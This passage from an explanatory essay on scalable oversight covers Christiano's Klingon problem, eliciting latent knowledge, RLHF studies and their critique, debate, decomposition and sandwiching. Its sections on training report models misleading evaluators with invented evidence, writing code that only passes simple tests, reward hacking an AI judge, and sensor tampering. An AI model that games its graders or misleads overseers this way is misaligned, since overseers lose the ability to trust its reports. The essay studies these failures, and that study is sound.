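Christiano's proposed solution, which he called a "vague hope", is to test explanations by prediction. A helper model explains a Klingon passage to a person, who then guesses the next word. Training rewards the helper when the guesses are right, and people later use its explanations to judge translations. A commenter on the post noted that the person could guess correctly from a false explanation. If a passage is a list of fruit and the next word is "pineapple", the helper could describe the passage as a discussion of a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Anthropic's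 descriptions of activations have a similar weakness, since false descriptions can still lead to a good reconstruction.

### When separate texts are enough

Whether the two sets of text contain enough information to determine the translation is partly a mathematical question. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, studied it with sperm whales in mind. They don't assume that whales use anything like English grammar or discuss the same subjects as people, but they do make four other assumptions:

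- A correct translator exists, and it is one of the candidates under consideration. The researchers imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both languages.
- Each candidate is one-to-one, so it never gives two different messages the same translation.
- Some source of judgment, such as a language model, can score how plausible an English text is as a translation of something a whale might say. It never rules out a correct translation completely.
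- A procedure can find the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall.

The researchers illustrate the idea with Welsh. A reader who knows no Welsh has three sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog", and four facts in English: sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids (tiny shrimp-like animals). Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" must mean shark. "Eog" must then mean salmon, and "bennog" herring.

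Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, another solution would fit equally well, with "siarc" as salmon, "eog" as herring and "bennog" as mysids. This solution would mistranslate the other sentences as "Salmon eat herring" and "Herring eat mysids", both of which are true statements.

In the mathematical version, each sentence links two things, as "sharks eat salmon" does. With high probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant multiple of

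log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things in the English facts, *r* is the number in the foreign-language facts, and *d* is the average number of links per thing. *m* is the number of foreign sentences available. *α* measures how closely the two sets of facts agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Collecting more sentences shrinks only the part of the formula that contains *m*. The other part shrinks only if the languages describe more links per thing or agree more about the world. If the agreement halves, the languages need four times as many links per thing to keep that part the same. A complex language is therefore easier to decipher than a simple one, because fewer wrong solutions fit it.

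A second model in the paper drops the assumption about sentence structure and instead uses nonsense to rule out wrong translators. Some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are implausible in any language, so a translator that keeps producing them is probably wrong. Suppose there are a million wrong translators, each of which turns messages into random texts, and 10% of texts are nonsense. Each translator has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.003%, of translating 100 messages without producing nonsense, so about 27 would remain. After 200 messages, probably none would.

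Goldwasser and colleagues generated artificial languages and tested both models only on those. The theorems show that the data can contain enough information to find a good translator, but the search might take an impractical amount of computing. The theory also requires a good way to judge what whales would plausibly say, which is hard to obtain without knowing what they say. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

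The theory leaves the problem of honest reporting largely open. It describes how to select a translator by the plausibility of its output, which works on average over many messages. This method is weakest when a single true message would seem implausible to people, and that message may be the one that matters most. The theory also doesn't explain how to make a model reveal what it has learned, including its doubts. A good answer to Christiano's problem might be that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps like a frog, but that the model isn't sure.

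### Judging a translator by the order of its sentences

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) turns part of this theory into a test. A system translates a text one segment at a time, without seeing the other segments. A language model then compares the translated segments in their original order with a shuffled version and chooses the order that makes more sense. If the translator invents its output, the segments won't build on one another, and the model will choose the original order about half the time. If the model chooses the original order clearly more often than that, it is evidence that the translator has captured some of the meaning.

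To test whether the score tracks real quality, the researchers used languages for which they had an English version to compare with. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little digital text. For individual articles, the shuffle score correlated at 0.54 with a score based on the English version. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over all the articles, the correlation across models rose to 0.96. In ten artificial languages designed to be very unlike human ones, the correlation was 0.78.

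The test is therefore much better at choosing a translator than at checking one translation. It can also miss consistent errors. If a translator turned every blood thinner in a discharge instruction into soybeans, the order of the text would make as much sense as before. Paradise and colleagues note that if a text's segments are numbered, a system that translated only the numbers could get a perfect score. A perfect translator can also fail the test if the animals only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?"

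### Two translators with identical grades

Plausibility is a poor guide when the truth differs from what a person would expect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) generalizes this problem. Latent knowledge is information that a model has learned and uses but doesn't report. The standard example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show, as summarized on LessWrong's page on the problem. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The model may have the information that this will happen, and the problem is how to train it to report it.

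An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a system that reads the model's internal state and answers questions in English. People grade its answers whenever they are confident of the truth. But two very different reporters would do well under this grading. A "direct translator" reports what the model has learned, and a "human simulator" reports what a person looking at the evidence would believe. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right.

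Suppose a harbor manager uses AI to translate notes from visiting crews. Nobody at the harbor reads the crews' language, so the manager grades only the translations that can be checked by looking out the office window.

| What the note means | What the manager sees | Direct translator | Human simulator | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three boats are at the dock. | Three boats | "Three boats are at the dock." | "Three boats are at the dock." | Both right |
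| Our flag is torn. | A torn flag | "Our flag is torn." | "Our flag is torn." | Both right |
| Our hull is cracked below the waterline. | A boat that looks sound | "Our hull is cracked below the waterline." | "Our hull is in good condition." | None |

After 1,000 graded notes, both translators have perfect scores, and another 10,000 notes of the same kind would leave them tied. A random audit wouldn't help, because the manager couldn't grade the note about the hull even if the audit selected it.

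Grading mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the manager misjudges 20 of the 1,000 notes, perhaps by overlooking a small boat behind a large one. The direct translator now scores 980, because the manager marks its true answers on those notes wrong. The human simulator scores 1,000, because it gives the answers the manager believes, so training that rewards high scores would favor the simulator.

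The example doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. A direct translator may be easier to learn, because it doesn't need a model of the manager's view from the window. But the supervisor can't tell from the grades which one training has produced. The cracked hull is an easy case, in which it is fairly clear what the model has learned and how to say it in plain language. Christiano argued in a talk that solving the problem even for such cases would be a large step toward safe AI.

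### Training a model to win approval

The best-known experiment on whether this happens with real people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings.

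The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they tried one reward model built for that task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

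| Task | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' wrong judgments, before and after training | Rise in the share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before. The story models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests without being correct.

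A later reexamination weakens this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models did not receive the stories. When the researchers repeated the training with the original setup, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

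They then gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They reran only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For the programs, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain that model.

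Wen and colleagues defended their design in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that withholding the stories from the reward model simulated a situation in which people have no time to check a long document.

The defense is reasonable for a supervisor who can't check, but the paper presented its training as standard practice, and the critique shows it wasn't. A reward model that never sees the story is like a rater who knows no Klingon, because both can reward only what sounds convincing. But in Christiano's example the model has learned the truth and could report it, while Wen's story models mostly lacked the information to answer correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with the right answer would learn to give a wrong one.

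Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw each complete problem and solution but not the correct answer. The model improved at first, but then its accuracy declined while the judge's approval kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits its judge's errors instead of doing the task. The judge was an AI model, not a person, but the trained model became less accurate even though it could have kept solving the problems correctly.

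### Debate before a weaker judge

One proposed remedy is debate, in which one AI model defends an answer, another attacks it or defends a rival answer, and a weaker judge decides. Its proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the model to write solutions as the solver and to argue as the critic that those solutions were wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

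With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

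Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They could confirm that the limits worked because they had the correct answers, which a supervisor in Christiano's situation would not have.

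Debate also depends on what the judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's decisions in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. For example, a critic might point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

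Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is based on only five pairs. If it holds, debate would do little to help the harbor manager, who would have no way to check a critic's claim that the hull is cracked.

Debate may help people more than it helps weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

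That is encouraging, because people who use AI today are usually in the same position as a judge with one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that in earlier experiments, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

But the gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the subject, and those in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than those with one adviser. Judging by the percentages, the debate group seems to have had 92 people. If so, its final score of 57.6% isn't reliably better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily have produced that increase, from 50.6%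 to 58.4%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Combining several human judges in a weighted vote worked best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges didn't improve significantly. When Carro and colleagues let similar AI judges discuss a case, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

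Christiano doubted from the start that debate would work for the Klingon problem. If one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims that it means "minor success", neither can point to a single passage that settles the matter.

### Breaking a claim into parts

Another remedy is to break a claim that nobody can check into smaller claims that people can check. In one version, called iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining AI answers to easier ones. The combined answer then helps train a better model.

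Decomposition works well when each part has a clear answer. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof that no one has read. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, question tables helped people make correct decisions more often about translations they couldn't read. Both cases support decomposition when each part can be reliably checked, but they don't show that it works otherwise.

Knowledge that comes from many weak clues is harder to divide. Suppose "qapla" appears in 200 passages of the Klingon texts, and each passage is 1.05 times as likely if the word means "great success" as if it means "minor success". If the two meanings start out equally likely, one passage raises the probability of "great success" from 50% to 51%, and ten raise it to 62%. If the clues are independent, all 200 together give odds of about 17,000 to 1 (1.05²⁰⁰). The model's near-certainty can be justified even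 though no single passage it shows the supervisor is convincing.

The supervisor could ask an AI assistant to assess each passage and then multiply the results, but a tiny bias in the assistant's answers would compound in the same way. If the passages were neutral and the assistant rated each at 1.05, the supervisor would again arrive at 17,000 to 1, but with no evidence. Spot-checking a single passage would be unlikely to reveal such a small exaggeration. As Christiano points out, the assistant would also have to interpret the other words in each passage, whose meanings may be as uncertain as that of "qapla".

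A related difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many steps that the error is hard to find, even for an opponent who is sure that the conclusion is wrong. To reduce this risk, theorists have proposed a form of debate in which one model breaks down the claim and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The experiments by Kenton, Elasky and Carro and their colleagues used simpler forms of debate, so they don't show whether this one works in practice.

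### Testing where the answers are known

A third approach is to try out an oversight method in a field that has qualified readers, but to keep those readers away until the end. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the people supervising it and that of the experts. Bowman and colleagues (2022) turned the idea, which came from Cotra, into an experimental procedure:

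1. Choose a task that experts can judge.
2. Have non-experts supervise a model on that task, using the method under test but no expert help.
3. Have the experts grade the results.

In an early experiment, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot answered test questions better than either the chatbot or people alone. Later studies have been less consistent. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing stronger AI systems, describes the benefits of combining people with AI as highly dependent on the task.

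Much of the evidence on supervisors who can't read an output has this design. The physicians who judged Chinese discharge instructions knew no Chinese, and bilingual physicians supplied the correct verdicts. Paradise and colleagues tested their shuffle score on languages with English versions so that others could use it for whales. Metzger used published English translations of Pali texts to measure how well AI models could spot bad translations. The models didn't see the published translations, so the same method can run on texts nobody has translated.

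Such tests can rule out a bad method. If a check fails on Pali passages that scholars have translated, there is little reason to trust it on untranslated ones. A good result is less conclusive, because the untranslated texts may differ in ways that matter, for instance by being more obscure or more badly damaged.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that earlier researchers had built to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had identified almost perfectly when a model with a deliberately planted flaw was about to write faulty code (an AUC of 0.993), but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through training. The faults in that training make the comparison less certain, since a model that is guessing may have no internal sign of deception to detect. Even so, a high score on planted cases did not guarantee success on others.

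For a more demanding test, the harbor manager could have a diver inspect 50 hulls and keep the results secret while the translator is in training. Suppose five of the hulls are cracked and the crews' notes mention the cracks. The direct translator would report all five, and the human simulator would report none. The manager should look at those five cases separately, because the simulator would still be right about the other 45 boats and score 90% overall.

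The test works because the diver knows something that the manager doesn't. If the manager then used the diver's findings for training, the translator might learn to report what a diver would believe, and the two kinds of translator would again agree except on damage that divers can't see. After each improvement in checking, the problem remains in cases that the best available checker would get wrong. The test can't be run when no human has the relevant knowledge.

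The remaining option is to judge the system by its results, such as by whether boats it described as sound later sink. Christiano considers it risky to rely on this alone. People can't measure everything they care about, and a system rewarded for good measurements may learn to interfere with them, as the plan that tampers with the cameras does.
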